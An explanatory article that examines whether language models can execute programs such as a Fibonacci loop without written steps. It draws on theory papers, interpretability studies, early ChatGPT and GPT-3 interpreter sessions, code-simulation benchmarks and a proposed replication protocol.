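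According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with d layers can decide whether two points in a network are connected if the network has at most 2^((d − 20)/2) points. The number of layers needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the size of the network, and 96 layers are enough for 2³⁸ points, or about 275 billion. Tracing a variable back through a chain of assignments is a similar problem, so a large model has enough layers to trace a short chain. If it loses track of one, suitable weights exist, but training may not have found them.

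Enough written steps further extend the range of problems a transformer can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that steps add little if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and considerably more if it is proportional to the length itself.

| Task | What each round does | Sequential depth needed in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of F(n) | Always the same | A fixed number of layers |
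| All digits of F(n) | Always the same | A fixed number of layers for one enormous division, or about log n doublings |
| Iterated squaring | Always the same | Probably one step per round |
| Shuffling five objects | Depends on the input | A number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the list's length |
| An arbitrary program | Depends on the program and its input | In the worst case, probably about one step per operation |

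### What trained models learn to do

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds the shortcuts. They trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata and sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate, although 16 layers are too few to take 100 moves one at a time. But the shortcuts were brittle. For example, a model that had learned to tell whether a list contains an odd number of ones did worse when the number of ones was unusual. It had probably learned to count the ones and then label the total as odd or even, but only for totals that were common in training.

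In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside models trained on a similar task. They generated a million lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and trained versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, both fairly small open models, to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Then they used patching to see how much of a list the model had processed by each layer. The amount roughly doubled from layer to layer, which is what happens when a model merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. If a model had worked through the list in order, each layer would have added only one rearrangement. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even and then found the rest by merging. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models.

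This is the most encouraging evidence for internal calculation, because the doubling route also works by merging rounds. But the models were trained on a single task and were given the correct order after every item during training. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so the merged results don't grow as Fibonacci numbers do. Accuracy was perfect up to roughly the length of the training lists, then dropped steeply.

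*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn to track state fairly efficiently at one fixed length, but need much more data to handle several lengths, even within the range they trained on. So a model that could calculate `fib(10)` internally might not have a method that also works for `fib(83)`.

Large commercial models have these difficulties too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of long state-tracking tasks in four tiers. None of the pretrained models tested, including closed frontier models, reliably solved even the tasks in the solvable class.

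Models trained on ordinary text may not keep a running state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave language models descriptions in which objects are put somewhere, moved and removed. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating the situation from token to token or from layer to layer. They handled removals with a tag that suppresses an object everywhere, which led to predictable mistakes.

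Gathering works for such descriptions because every operation is in the text, where an attention head can attend to it. The Fibonacci program contains the addition only once, along with the number 83. The other 82 rounds are not in the prompt, so a model that could only gather information this way could not run the loop internally, however many layers it had.

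## Language models asked to act as a code interpreter

Others had tried to make GPT models run programs before Millière did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were asking it to act as a computer terminal. Several published their prompts and the replies, so anyone can compare the model's output with what a real machine would have printed. The comparison is most useful when a program contains a mistake or does something unusual, because a model that only imitates typical output will miss it.

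### A pretended Linux terminal

Jonas Degrave, a researcher at DeepMind, described the best-known session on his blog, engraved.blog, and credited the idea to Frederic Besse. He told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and to reply only with the terminal's output, which left it no room to write out intermediate steps.

Degrave had ChatGPT create a file and fill it with jokes, and ChatGPT displayed the jokes when he opened the file. That requires no disk, because the earlier messages are part of the prompt and attention heads can copy from them. ChatGPT also gave the correct output for a short Python calculation and a program that lists the first ten prime numbers.

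Degrave's commands also appear in LangChain's *ChatGPT Clone*, a page of documentation for a programming library, together with the replies of another OpenAI model:

| What the command does | The model's reply | What a real machine would print |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 6 by 5, adds 3 and prints the sum after `Result:` | `Result: 33` | `Result:33` |
| Finds every prime below 59,049 and prints the first ten | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 | The same ten numbers |
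| Runs a script that opens a quotation mark and never closes it | `Hello from Docker` | An error message |
| Measures the response time of bbc.com | 14.945 ms, three times in a row | Times that differ slightly |
| Asks GitHub for the latest version of PyTorch, a programming library | 1.8.1 | The version current on that day |

The model probably calculated the 33 rather than recalling it, since the calculation takes only two operations on small numbers and few web pages are likely to contain this exact program with its output. But the model put a space between the colon and the number, as people usually do, even though the program doesn't print one.

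The ten primes are correct, but the model can't have found them the way the program does. The program tests every number up to 59,048 before it discards all but the first ten primes, which takes roughly 170 million divisions. Degrave noticed that his computer took 30 seconds to run it while ChatGPT took only about 10, and joked that the virtual machine was already faster than his laptop. A procedure that stopped at the tenth prime would need only 134 divisions. The model could also have recalled the list, which appears on many web pages, without doing any division.

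The script with the missing quotation mark was obviously meant to print "Hello from Docker", the kind of line such scripts usually print, and the model printed it. HackerNoon's *how to build a python interpreter inside chatgpt* describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT pretended to run a script that trains a small neural network on data from a file. ChatGPT had no access to the file, yet the writer found its output correct. It couldn't have calculated the results without the data, so it must have recalled them or made up plausible ones. When the writer then gave the network an input size that didn't fit the data, ChatGPT still printed results.

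The network responses are invented. The imaginary machine had no graphics card in Degrave's session and a GeForce in LangChain's. ChatGPT gave 1.12.1 as the latest version of PyTorch, which surprised Degrave because that version came out in August 2022 and he understood the training data to end in September 2021. Some later text may have got into the data, or ChatGPT may have guessed well. It hadn't looked the number up, because PyTorch 1.13 had been out since October. *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine*, from TechRadar, suggests that the training data included Linux manuals and logs of real terminal sessions, which would have given the model many examples of what usually follows a command.

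Still, imitation doesn't explain everything. In another session that December, a user piped the output of a tiny program that prints "ho ho" through a command that changes every h to g. ChatGPT answered "go go", which it is very unlikely to have recalled. The same user tried a loop that counts down from 6 to 3 and skips the 5. The output should have been 6, 4, 3, but ChatGPT gave 5, 4, 3. So it could carry one change through to the output but failed to track two variables over four rounds, which is far less than it would need to do to calculate 83.

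### GPT-3 and the tenth Fibonacci number

One of the most informative cases from this period also involves Fibonacci numbers. In a Twitter thread by John Wiseman, GPT-3 used a Python tool to find the 10th Fibonacci number and then the 100th. The programmer Theia Vogel saw the thread and explains in vgel.me's *GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them* that the tool contributed nothing. GPT-3 gave the correct answer even though it got only an empty line back, because its functions returned their results without printing them and the software passed on only printed text.

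Vogel calls that answer memorized and seems to mean both numbers. If so, GPT-3 produced all 21 digits of the 100th Fibonacci number, 354224848179261915075, from a prompt that contained a Fibonacci program but not its output. Millière reported a similar result with a 17-digit number, F(83). The 100th number probably appears on more web pages than the 83rd because people like round figures, so Vogel's case doesn't prove that GPT had stored F(83). But it does make recall a more plausible explanation for Millière's result.

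Vogel then simulated a session using a prompt that contained a recursive Fibonacci function, a call to `fibonacci(10)` and the word "Observation:", after which the software would normally insert Python's output. Instead of running Python, Vogel looked at the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the next token. It assigned 99.65 per cent to `55` and 0.03 per cent to 89, the next Fibonacci number.

GPT-3 therefore produced the right number after a single forward pass, with no written steps. Recall is a much simpler explanation than calculation, though calculation is possible in principle. A recursive function of this kind calls itself repeatedly for the same values, and a computer that follows it literally makes 177 calls to get to 55.

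Next, Vogel typed in false observations. When the observation was 17, GPT-3 gave 17 as the 10th Fibonacci number, and it did the same with any other number from 1 to 144. When the observation was 0, "NaN" or the nonsense word "figwit", GPT-3 gave 55 instead. Vogel couldn't explain why it repeated 17 but not "figwit", when both were equally unexpected.

The answer 17 was wrong, but the model had apparently stored the right one. The same could be true of the wrong answer Millière got, though his prompt presumably contained no false number to override the stored answer.

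GPT-3 did much worse on a problem whose answer it was unlikely to have seen. Vogel asked for the area of a room measuring 1,065 by 88,675 metres, which is 94,438,875 square metres. Without a calculator, GPT-3 gave 945,937,500. With a pretend calculator that returned 1, it rejected the result and gave 9,521,875. When the calculator returned 1441, it gave 9,541,875. Vogel describes the first answer as completely random, but the other two are not quite random. They are one digit short and wrong in the middle, but they begin with 9 and end in 875, as the correct product does. GPT-3 may have estimated the size and worked out the ending separately, as a model could do for the digits of F(83) that take little computation.

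GPT-3 could also make mistakes when it only had to copy the correct output. Vogel wrote a tool called Numby that returns any number it is given, except 5, for which it returns "5numby". After four ordinary examples, GPT-3 received "5numby" but reported 5, following the pattern of the earlier answers.

### Functions that nobody had published

When a model is asked for famous numbers, it is hard to rule out that it recalled them. In January 2023, Lior Fox (2023) tried to avoid this problem by describing functions to ChatGPT in English, giving them meaningless names and using lists of arbitrary letters as inputs. All the functions were recursive, meaning they call themselves on a smaller or altered list.

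One function reverses a list by applying itself to everything after the first letter, then outputting the first letter. Given the list l, f, r, r, d, h, x, ChatGPT immediately gave the correct answer, x, h, d, r, r, f, l. It then added a trace of the recursive calls, but a trace written after the answer can't have helped produce it.

ChatGPT can't have memorized the answer for these seven letters. It didn't need to carry out the recursion either, because the function reverses a list, as ChatGPT said when Fox asked what the function does. Once a model has recognized this, attention heads can copy the letters from last to first, one per output token. This shortcut works even for lists the model has never seen, so a correct answer to a new input is not by itself evidence that the model followed the program.

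Another function tests whether a list reads the same in both directions. It compares the first and last letters, removes them and calls itself on the rest. ChatGPT wrote a trace before giving its answer, and all four answers that Fox shows are correct. X stands for a different letter at each level of recursion, and ChatGPT usually retrieved the right one as the calls returned.

But in the trace for h, p, q, l, l, q, p, h, ChatGPT never compared the two h's. The verdict was still right because they happen to match. The transcript doesn't show whether ChatGPT was lucky or the verdict didn't depend on the trace. The second is quite possible, since a transformer can compare four pairs of letters in parallel within one pass.

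Fox then invented functions that are harder to recognize. One removes the first letter, adds h and f at the end and calls itself on the result, so it never stops. Starting from y, u, j, the list should grow by one letter with every call:

y u j → u j h f → j h f h f → h f h f h f → …

ChatGPT wrote the first three lists correctly, then dropped letters and ended up repeating the same few short lists until its reply broke off. Fox was very impressed that it could produce an "infinite" recursion. He was right that the function never stops, but its lists should never repeat, and language models often get stuck in loops with any kind of text. The output looks more like a generic endless recursion than the one this function would produce.

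His last function calls itself twice at each level. For k, P, M, c, d, l it should output d, M, k. ChatGPT split the list correctly but output only k, and this was the best of several attempts. Fox concedes that the model "cannot 'really' compute" and that his examples are curated. He finds it remarkable that the model gets as far as it does, which seems fair. ChatGPT did well on the two functions that programmers know from textbooks and poorly on the two that Fox made up. Four examples are too few to support a firm conclusion, but this is what one would expect if ChatGPT relied mostly on recognizing functions.

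### A list of values and a worked solution

When a language model simulates a program, the output it prints can also serve as its intermediate steps. In mathspp's *running python inside chatgpt*, ChatGPT acted as a Python interpreter and printed the first 15 Fibonacci numbers, from 1 to 610. It may have recalled the list, or it may have calculated each new number by adding the previous two.

In *ChatGPT: it has no inner monologue or meta-cognition* (2023), the programmer Luke Plant used a sequence that no model could have memorized. He defined a "Glibolia function" that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 5n + 7. ChatGPT applied it correctly to 1 and to 16. Plant then asked ChatGPT to apply the function seven times, starting from 1, and give only the answer.

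ChatGPT ignored the instruction and listed eight values, nearly all of them wrong. It then gave 644 as the answer, when the correct one is 31. Plant calls everything after the 12 "complete nonsense". A closer look suggests something slightly different:

| Rounds done | ChatGPT's value | What the rule gives for ChatGPT's previous value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (start) | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
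| 2 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 43 | 33 | 3 |
| 4 | 232 | 222 | 22 |
| 5 | 119 | 116 | 11 |
| 6 | 644 | 602 | 62 |
| 7 | 322 | 322 | 31 |

ChatGPT's serious mistake came in the second round, where it treated 12 as odd. The rule for odd numbers would give 67, but ChatGPT wrote 66. After that, it chose the correct half of the rule every time, and its arithmetic was roughly right and once exact. ChatGPT therefore seems to have followed the rule loosely, carrying errors from one value to the next, rather than listing random numbers.

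It also miscounted. The number 644 is the seventh in the list, but the list begins with the starting value, 1, so the result of seven rounds is the eighth number, 322. The same mistake is easy to make on Millière's question about the 83rd Fibonacci number.

Plant then asked for the working at each step, and ChatGPT got everything right. For each round it wrote the calculation, the result and whether the result was even or odd, as in "5 * 3 + 7 = 22 ... (even)". Plant concludes that ChatGPT can't do multistep calculations in its head and does better when it thinks out loud. But it had also thought out loud the first time, in that it wrote down every value, though not the work between them. With a bare list, the model must check whether the last number is even, choose the rule and do the arithmetic before it writes the next number. A worked solution spreads these operations over many tokens,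 so it also matters how much the model writes.

This is a single conversation in which ChatGPT succeeded on the second attempt. Another try might have gone differently, and Plant mentions that ChatGPT doesn't always disregard its earlier mistakes. Trying this with later chatbots would also be a different test, because many of them reason in hidden text before they answer, as Plant noted in a 2025 update.

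Finally, Plant asked ChatGPT why its two answers differed. It claimed that it had first given the seventh even number in the sequence, but its list contains only five even numbers. Plant takes this as proof that asking a model about its own reasoning is pointless, because the model makes up an explanation from the text in front of it. One bad explanation falls a little short of proof, but his advice is sensible, and it also applies to Vogel's session. That prompt included a made-up line saying that GPT-3 hadn't needed Python. GPT-3 agreed and said it had used its "knowledge of the Fibonacci sequence to calculate" the number. That sentence covers both recall and calculation, and it isn't evidence for either.

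### A transformer built to run programs

None of these models reliably carried out an unfamiliar program, even with written steps. Transformers are capable of doing so, however. In Percepta's *Field Notes* of 11 March 2026, Christos Tzamos and others at the company presented a small transformer that runs ordinary programs for millions of steps.

In *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a user first converts a program written in a language such as C into WebAssembly, a simple set of instructions that web browsers can run. The transformer receives these instructions as its prompt and writes a trace, a record of what each instruction does. To add 3 and 5, for example, it writes separate lines for the values 03, 05 and 08, then writes that the output is 08 and that the program has halted.

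Each line also records how the instruction changes the height of the stack, the pile of values the program is working on. The 3 and the 5 each add one item. The addition takes two items off and puts their sum back, so the height changes by −1. A transformer can't keep the height in one place and update it, so Percepta's model adds up all the changes so far, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 here. It finds its place in the program the same way, by adding up how far each instruction has moved it.

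To read a stored value, an attention head has to find the position with the right address. Percepta's heads do this with only two numbers per position. If the head is looking for address i, each address j gets the score

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The score is highest when j equals i, because any difference makes the square on the right larger than zero. When the head looks up address 3, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The head copies the value with the highest score, and the following layers use it to work out the next part of the trace. This is much like the memory Millière had in mind, except that here the model has written every value down.

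Using two numbers per head also makes the search fast. An ordinary attention head compares its query with every earlier position, so each new token takes longer than the last. With two numbers, every position is a point on a plane, and the software can find the highest-scoring point without checking them all. This makes traces of millions of tokens practical, but it doesn't change what the transformer can compute in one pass.

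The model in the announcement has 7 layers, each with 18 heads, and uses vectors of 36 numbers. Based on the code Tzamos published, the layers contain about 63,500 weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. He reports that the model processes more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and scores 100 per cent on Sudoku benchmarks. It solved one famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a conventional solver step by step.

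Percepta almost certainly constructed the model's weights rather than training them on examples, although its announcement is ambiguous. In one sentence Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", and in the next he mentions the "compilation machinery" that Percepta built to generate the weights. *Loom*, a description of a similar machine, classes Percepta's weights as "constructed or trained, unspecified". But Percepta describes its published code as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights, and the blogger at austegard.com, who tried to validate the claims in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, interprets the system the same way. Tzamos also promises that the transformer will run any correct solver correctly, whatever the puzzle. Engineers can promise this about weights they have worked out themselves, but training on examples would support only a claim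 about accuracy.

Percepta's model shows that transformers can run programs if they have the right weights and can write out the steps. It doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces such weights, and the 2022 and 2023 sessions suggest that it hadn't, at least in those models. When a model runs a program rather than imitating its output, what it writes depends on the instructions and the earlier values. In Percepta's trace, the 08 depends on the 03 and the 05, and a different instruction would lead to a different line. The reply "Hello from Docker", however, didn't depend on the quotation mark that should have prevented it. A written trace doesn't guarantee this kind of dependence, since Fox's repeating lists also look like a trace.

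Percepta's model could probably run Millière's program easily. A Fibonacci loop in WebAssembly takes perhaps a dozen instructions per round, or about a thousand for 83 rounds, and Tzamos says the trace uses at most five tokens per instruction. Even if the model had to process the long numbers in two halves, it would finish in well under a second. It would write thousands of tokens in the process, however, so if GPT replied to Millière with only the number, it did something quite different.

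## Programs that look like Fibonacci but are not

Altering a well-known program so that its output is unfamiliar can show whether a model follows the code or only recognizes it. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues tried this in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024), using GPT models of the same generation as those Millière used. One of their programs computes Fibonacci numbers.

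### Fibonacci and Padovan, round by round

The researchers paired five well-known functions with variants that do something slightly different. They wrote each function the way it most often appears on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but removed its name so that the name wouldn't give it away. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 then had to work out what each function returns, without an interpreter. In slightly shortened form, this was the Fibonacci function:

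```
def f(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    if n <= 1:
        return n
    for i in range(1, n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return b
```

Its variant, shortened in the same way, computes the Padovan sequence, which adds the terms two and three places back:

```
def g(n):
    a, b, c = 1, 1, 1
    for i in range(3, n + 1):
        a, b, c = b, c, a + b
    return c
```

Both loops add `a` and `b` and then shift the values along. But `f` carries two numbers from one round to the next and `g` carries three, so in `g` the newest number has to wait a round before it enters a sum. For n = 10 the values develop like this:

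| Round | `a`, `b` in `f(10)` | `a`, `b`, `c` in `g(10)` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 5, 8 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 8, 13 | 4, 5, 7 |
| 7 | 13, 21 | 5, 7, 9 |
| 8 | 21, 34 | 7, 9, 12 |
| 9 | 34, 55 | (finished) |

So `f(10)` is 55 and `g(10)` is 12.

Each model simulated each function 50 times. Both models were accurate on all five familiar functions and did much worse on the variants. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* and found the same pattern in Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. With 50 tries, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop but too large to rank the variants finely.

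The 2024 paper reports only that small changes to a program led to errors of a large order of magnitude. It doesn't give the number of wrong Padovan answers that were Fibonacci numbers, which would be the most useful thing to know about the failures. Fibonacci answers would produce large errors, because for n = 20 the Fibonacci function returns 6765 and the Padovan function returns only 200, but other mistakes could produce errors as large.

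### Recognition or difficulty

A variant may also be harder than the original. La Malfa and colleagues chose variants that leave the length and the computational complexity of the code unchanged, but that doesn't make the work identical:

| Familiar function | Variant | Extra work in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | Padovan numbers | One more value to carry, but one round fewer |
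| Bubble sort, smallest number first | Bubble sort, largest number first | One subtraction in each comparison |
| Sum of the whole numbers below n | Adds the even ones and subtracts the odd ones | A check on each number |
| Is n prime? | Is n + 1 prime? | One addition |
| Sum of Collatz numbers | Sum of the even Collatz numbers | A choice of which numbers to add |

(Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The Collatz rule halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1.)

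Difficulty probably accounts for part of the drop on Padovan, since three values are easier to mix up than two. But Padovan numbers grow slowly, so the additions are easier on long runs. For n = 83 the function returns a number with only ten digits, against 17 for Fibonacci. Difficulty explains very little of the drop on the prime test. A model that can tell whether 11 is prime should not have much trouble when a line of code first turns 10 into 11. Unfamiliarity seems the better explanation for most of the drop.

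No model can have stored the sorted version of 30 random numbers, however, so this isn't yet recall. The model can recognize the function and then use a shortcut, as with Fox's reversed list. One reply from GPT-3.5-Turbo is fairly clear evidence of such a shortcut. The model received a bubble sort and a list in which 58 appears four times. It returned the numbers in the right order but included 58 only three times. Bubble sort only swaps numbers and can't lose one, so the model had not followed the swaps.

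The same model wrote less for long lists than for short ones but still sorted lists of 40 numbers accurately. La Malfa and colleagues call this a "lazy execution regime". GPT-4 did worse when they told it to simulate sorting functions line by line than when it could choose its own method. With less common sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote out the expected steps but failed even on short lists.

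A model that recognizes the Fibonacci function could either recall a stored number or use a shortcut. The five pairs therefore support the broader claim that these models relied on knowing what a familiar function is for, rather than recall specifically. The prime test is harder to interpret because its answer is only yes or no, so a model that guesses will often be right.

The researchers also looked at how a related model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, completes an unfinished function. When they gave it a template of the Fibonacci function, its most likely next tokens all fitted that function, and none suggested Padovan. When they gave it the Padovan template, the third most likely token was the beginning of "fib", so the model gave some probability to the wrong function.

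This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Code for Fibonacci numbers is far more common than code for Padovan numbers, so a good predictor should give Fibonacci some probability when it processes similar lines. The test also measures how the model continues code, and a model could misname a function and still calculate its output correctly. The test does show that the model treats the two functions as similar, which is a precondition for giving one function's numbers as the other's output.

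A standard method of detecting memorized text gave almost the same results for Fibonacci and Padovan, although the models did far better on Fibonacci. The method looks at the least likely tokens in a passage, on the theory that a memorized passage contains few surprises. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that it fails because code is so regular that even its least likely tokens reveal little.

### Steps the models could have written

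The prompts for the five pairs allowed written reasoning, and usually included the instruction to "think step by step", so the failures on the variants are not failures of implicit reasoning alone. If anything, this makes them stronger evidence against the idea that GPT ran Millière's program internally. A model that often gets a short variant wrong when it can write out its reasoning at any length is unlikely to do 82 exact additions correctly without writing anything.

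In another test, La Malfa and colleagues gave the models programs of 10 to 50 lines with no loops, in which each line adds, subtracts or copies a variable. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were fairly reliable, while older models such as Llama-2-70B failed on even the short programs. Most errors came in replies that gave only the final result without the steps, including more than 95 per cent of GPT-4's errors.

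That figure means little without the same figure for GPT-4's correct replies. If most of those also skipped the steps, bare answers were simply common. The experiment also didn't control when GPT-4 skipped the steps, so it may have skipped them on programs that were harder for some other reason.

Two replies in the 2024 paper are meant to show the effect. Each responds to a program with five loops of ten rounds, where each loop changes one variable. In one reply the model gave only its results, −1024, 1024, −1, 21 and −20. The third should be 1, because ten multiplications by −1 cancel out. In the other reply the model explained each loop before it answered 19, 19, 11, 10 and −1024, and the paper presents this as a correct simulation. But this reply also has a sign error, because the last loop multiplies 1 by −2 ten times, which gives 1024.

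The longer reply also contains less simulation than it appears to. For each loop, the model described the change and then gave the value after the tenth round without writing out the rounds in between. It must have multiplied or taken powers to get those values, either from memory or in its layers. So even a reply with numbered steps can leave the loop itself to implicit reasoning.

To force the models to write everything out, La Malfa and colleagues devised a prompt called Chain of Simulation, which tells the model to go through the program instruction by instruction and report all values at the end of each round. They reported in 2024 that it improved performance on the variants, where the ordinary step-by-step prompt had been ineffective, but in their 2025 paper they described the gain as marginal. On programs without loops, the prompt also helped GPT-4 but not Llama-3-70B. On the descending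 bubble sort, it worked only when the code stated the comparison plainly. When the researchers wrote the swap in a more roundabout way, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had zero accuracy.

Writing out every step doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right values, either. In one program, `a4` takes the value of `a3` while `a3` is 20, and later lines change `a3`. GPT-4 applied two of those later changes before copying the value to `a4`, and concluded that `a4` was 22.

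### Long programs and nested loops

Program length matters less when the model can ignore part of the program. La Malfa and colleagues wrote programs of 20 and 30 lines in which only 5 to 20 lines affect the answer. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B did better when fewer lines were relevant, so they could skip some of the irrelevant ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell steeply as the share of relevant lines approached 100%. This fits the idea that models are limited by the number of steps that depend on each other, though a program with more relevant lines also gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

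Loops allow a sharper test, because each nested loop adds little text but multiplies the number of rounds. With n = 10, one loop runs 10 rounds, two nested loops run 100 and three run 1,000. In the prompt printed for this test, the researchers ask for only the solution. They also kept the results between −1024 and 1024 so that large numbers wouldn't cause failures. Accuracy dropped most with three or more nested loops.

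GPT-4 almost certainly has fewer than a thousand layers, so it can't have gone through the thousand rounds of a triple loop one at a time when it answered correctly without writing anything. A formula can give the answer instead. The simplest program in the test starts at −2 and adds 2 in every round, so ten rounds give −2 + 2 × 10 = 18. With three nested loops, the same method needs only a larger multiplication. Lower accuracy on nested loops therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model executes the rounds internally until it runs out of layers. Accuracy could fall because the rounds multiply, or because the right formula becomes harder to find.

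GPT-4 did clearly better than Llama-3-70B on nested loops, although Llama-3-70B was the best model on programs without loops. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from GPT-4's replies that it implicitly unrolled the loops and guessed the result by pattern matching. GPT-4 does seem to have used some kind of shortcut, but we can't tell which one from its replies alone.

### The same problem in words and in code

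One of Millière's two prompts was in English and the other in Python, so they differed in notation as well as content. Code may suit these models better. La Malfa and colleagues tested this possibility with a story about people who exchange goods. In the English version, one person might give three apples to another. In the code version, one variable goes down by three and another goes up by three. Both versions describe every exchange and ask how many goods someone has at the end.

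GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with the code than with the English version. In the 2025 follow-up, GPT-4 did better with the English version, while its successor, GPT-4o, did better with the code, especially on long problems. As the number of exchanges grew, each model's accuracy fell in much the same way in both versions.

Code therefore had no general advantage once both versions contained the full procedure. If Millière used GPT-4, its success with his program is hard to attribute to Python itself. His program gave the steps for computing the number, which his question did not include. However, the models in the goods test were again free to write out steps, and notation might matter more when they aren't.

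In the English version, GPT-4o would subtract goods from the giver without adding them to the receiver, or merge two purchases into one. Code sometimes helped, perhaps because it puts each change on its own line, where it is harder to overlook.

Familiarity can also distort the English side of such a comparison. The 2025 paper includes an older test in which objects move between boxes, along with a new version in code. When given the beginnings of the original English problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct continued them almost word for word and supplied the answers. A good score on those problems may therefore be partly due to the model having seen them in training.

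### Predicting program output since 2025

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and newer ones do much better if they can reason first. Many evaluations use CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input whose output the model must predict. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, argue that such functions are too simple to represent real software. They added code from popular projects and tested ten models. On output prediction, performance was 36 per cent lower on the more complex problems than on the simpler ones. That average covers five models that reason at length and five that reason little or not at all, so it doesn't measure implicit reasoning separately. The models with high reasoning effort did consistently better.

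Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, make it possible to keep the two conditions apart. They took 371 programs, most of them from programming contests, and made a shorter and a longer input for each. The models had no tools and had to reply with the output alone in a fixed format. Two further tasks asked for the values of certain variables during a loop and after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models that the researchers tested in both conditions:

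| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter input | Output, longer input | Values during the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
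| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues label GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting "off", but it was the provider's minimal setting, so the model may still have reasoned a little before it answered. They switched reasoning off for the other two models as far as the provider allows.

When the models answered without written reasoning, their accuracy depended little on input length, and Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better on the longer inputs. If these models ran the loops internally, more rounds should have lowered their accuracy sharply, as they did when Qwen3.8-27B reasoned in writing.

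One of the programs suggests how a model may get the answer without simulating every step. The program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a running total after each character. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 rounds and the program prints 251502. But the totals after each "01" are 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on, or 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4, 4 × 5. The output is therefore 501 × 502, and a model that spots the pattern needs one multiplication. Chen and colleagues point out that one can't tell from accuracy whether a model simulated the program, found a formula or recognized the algorithm.

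In Chen and colleagues' counts, the three settings with reasoning minimal or off produced 240 correct outputs on the longer inputs. In at least 121 of these cases, the same model got the same program wrong on the shorter input. This suggests that the models did not always run the programs round by round, since a model that did would rarely get the longer input right and the shorter one wrong. Some of the 121 may be luck, because each model answered each task only once, and some longer inputs may lead to an obvious output, such as zero. With high reasoning, four models together produced only 26 such cases among the Python programs, even though they gave far more correct answers.

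Knowing the algorithm wasn't enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol on minimal reasoning solved 20 per cent of the tasks with textbook algorithms, compared with about 30 per cent of those with Python contest programs. The researchers had made up the inputs for the textbook algorithms, so the outputs, unlike the 83rd Fibonacci number, were probably not on the internet.

### How to repeat the demonstration

A proper repeat of Millière's demonstration would take few resources. It needs a model that lets the user turn off both tools and hidden reasoning, and a prompt that requests only the number. The experimenter would discard any reply that contains earlier terms. If the model samples tokens at random, each prompt should be run several times. The tests should cover values of n from about 5 to 90, so that the conclusion doesn't rest on one famous number.

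Two prompts should ask the direct question, one for each numbering. The first would ask for F(n) and state that F(1) and F(2) are both 1. The second would ask for the nth number in the list that starts 0, 1, 1. A third prompt would give the rule in English, as in the goods story, and a fourth would give the program. If the model does as well with the English rule as with the program, its success depends on the procedure rather than the notation.

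The most important control is to change the starting values. The loop `a, b = b, a + b` runs exactly as many rounds from 2 and 5 as from 0 and 1, but the output is no longer a Fibonacci number:

| Starting values | After 9 rounds (10th in the list) | After 10 rounds | After 83 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (Fibonacci) | 34 | 55 | 99194853094755497 |
| 2, 1 (Lucas numbers) | 76 | 123 | 221806434537978679 |
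| 2, 5 | 212 | 343 | 618585846917000667 |

The three rows go from famous to obscure, with the Lucas numbers in the middle because they are fairly well known among mathematicians. The number of rounds stays the same, so if accuracy falls from row to row, familiarity matters. If a model answers 55 where the program gives 343, it has probably matched the loop to Fibonacci without using the starting values.

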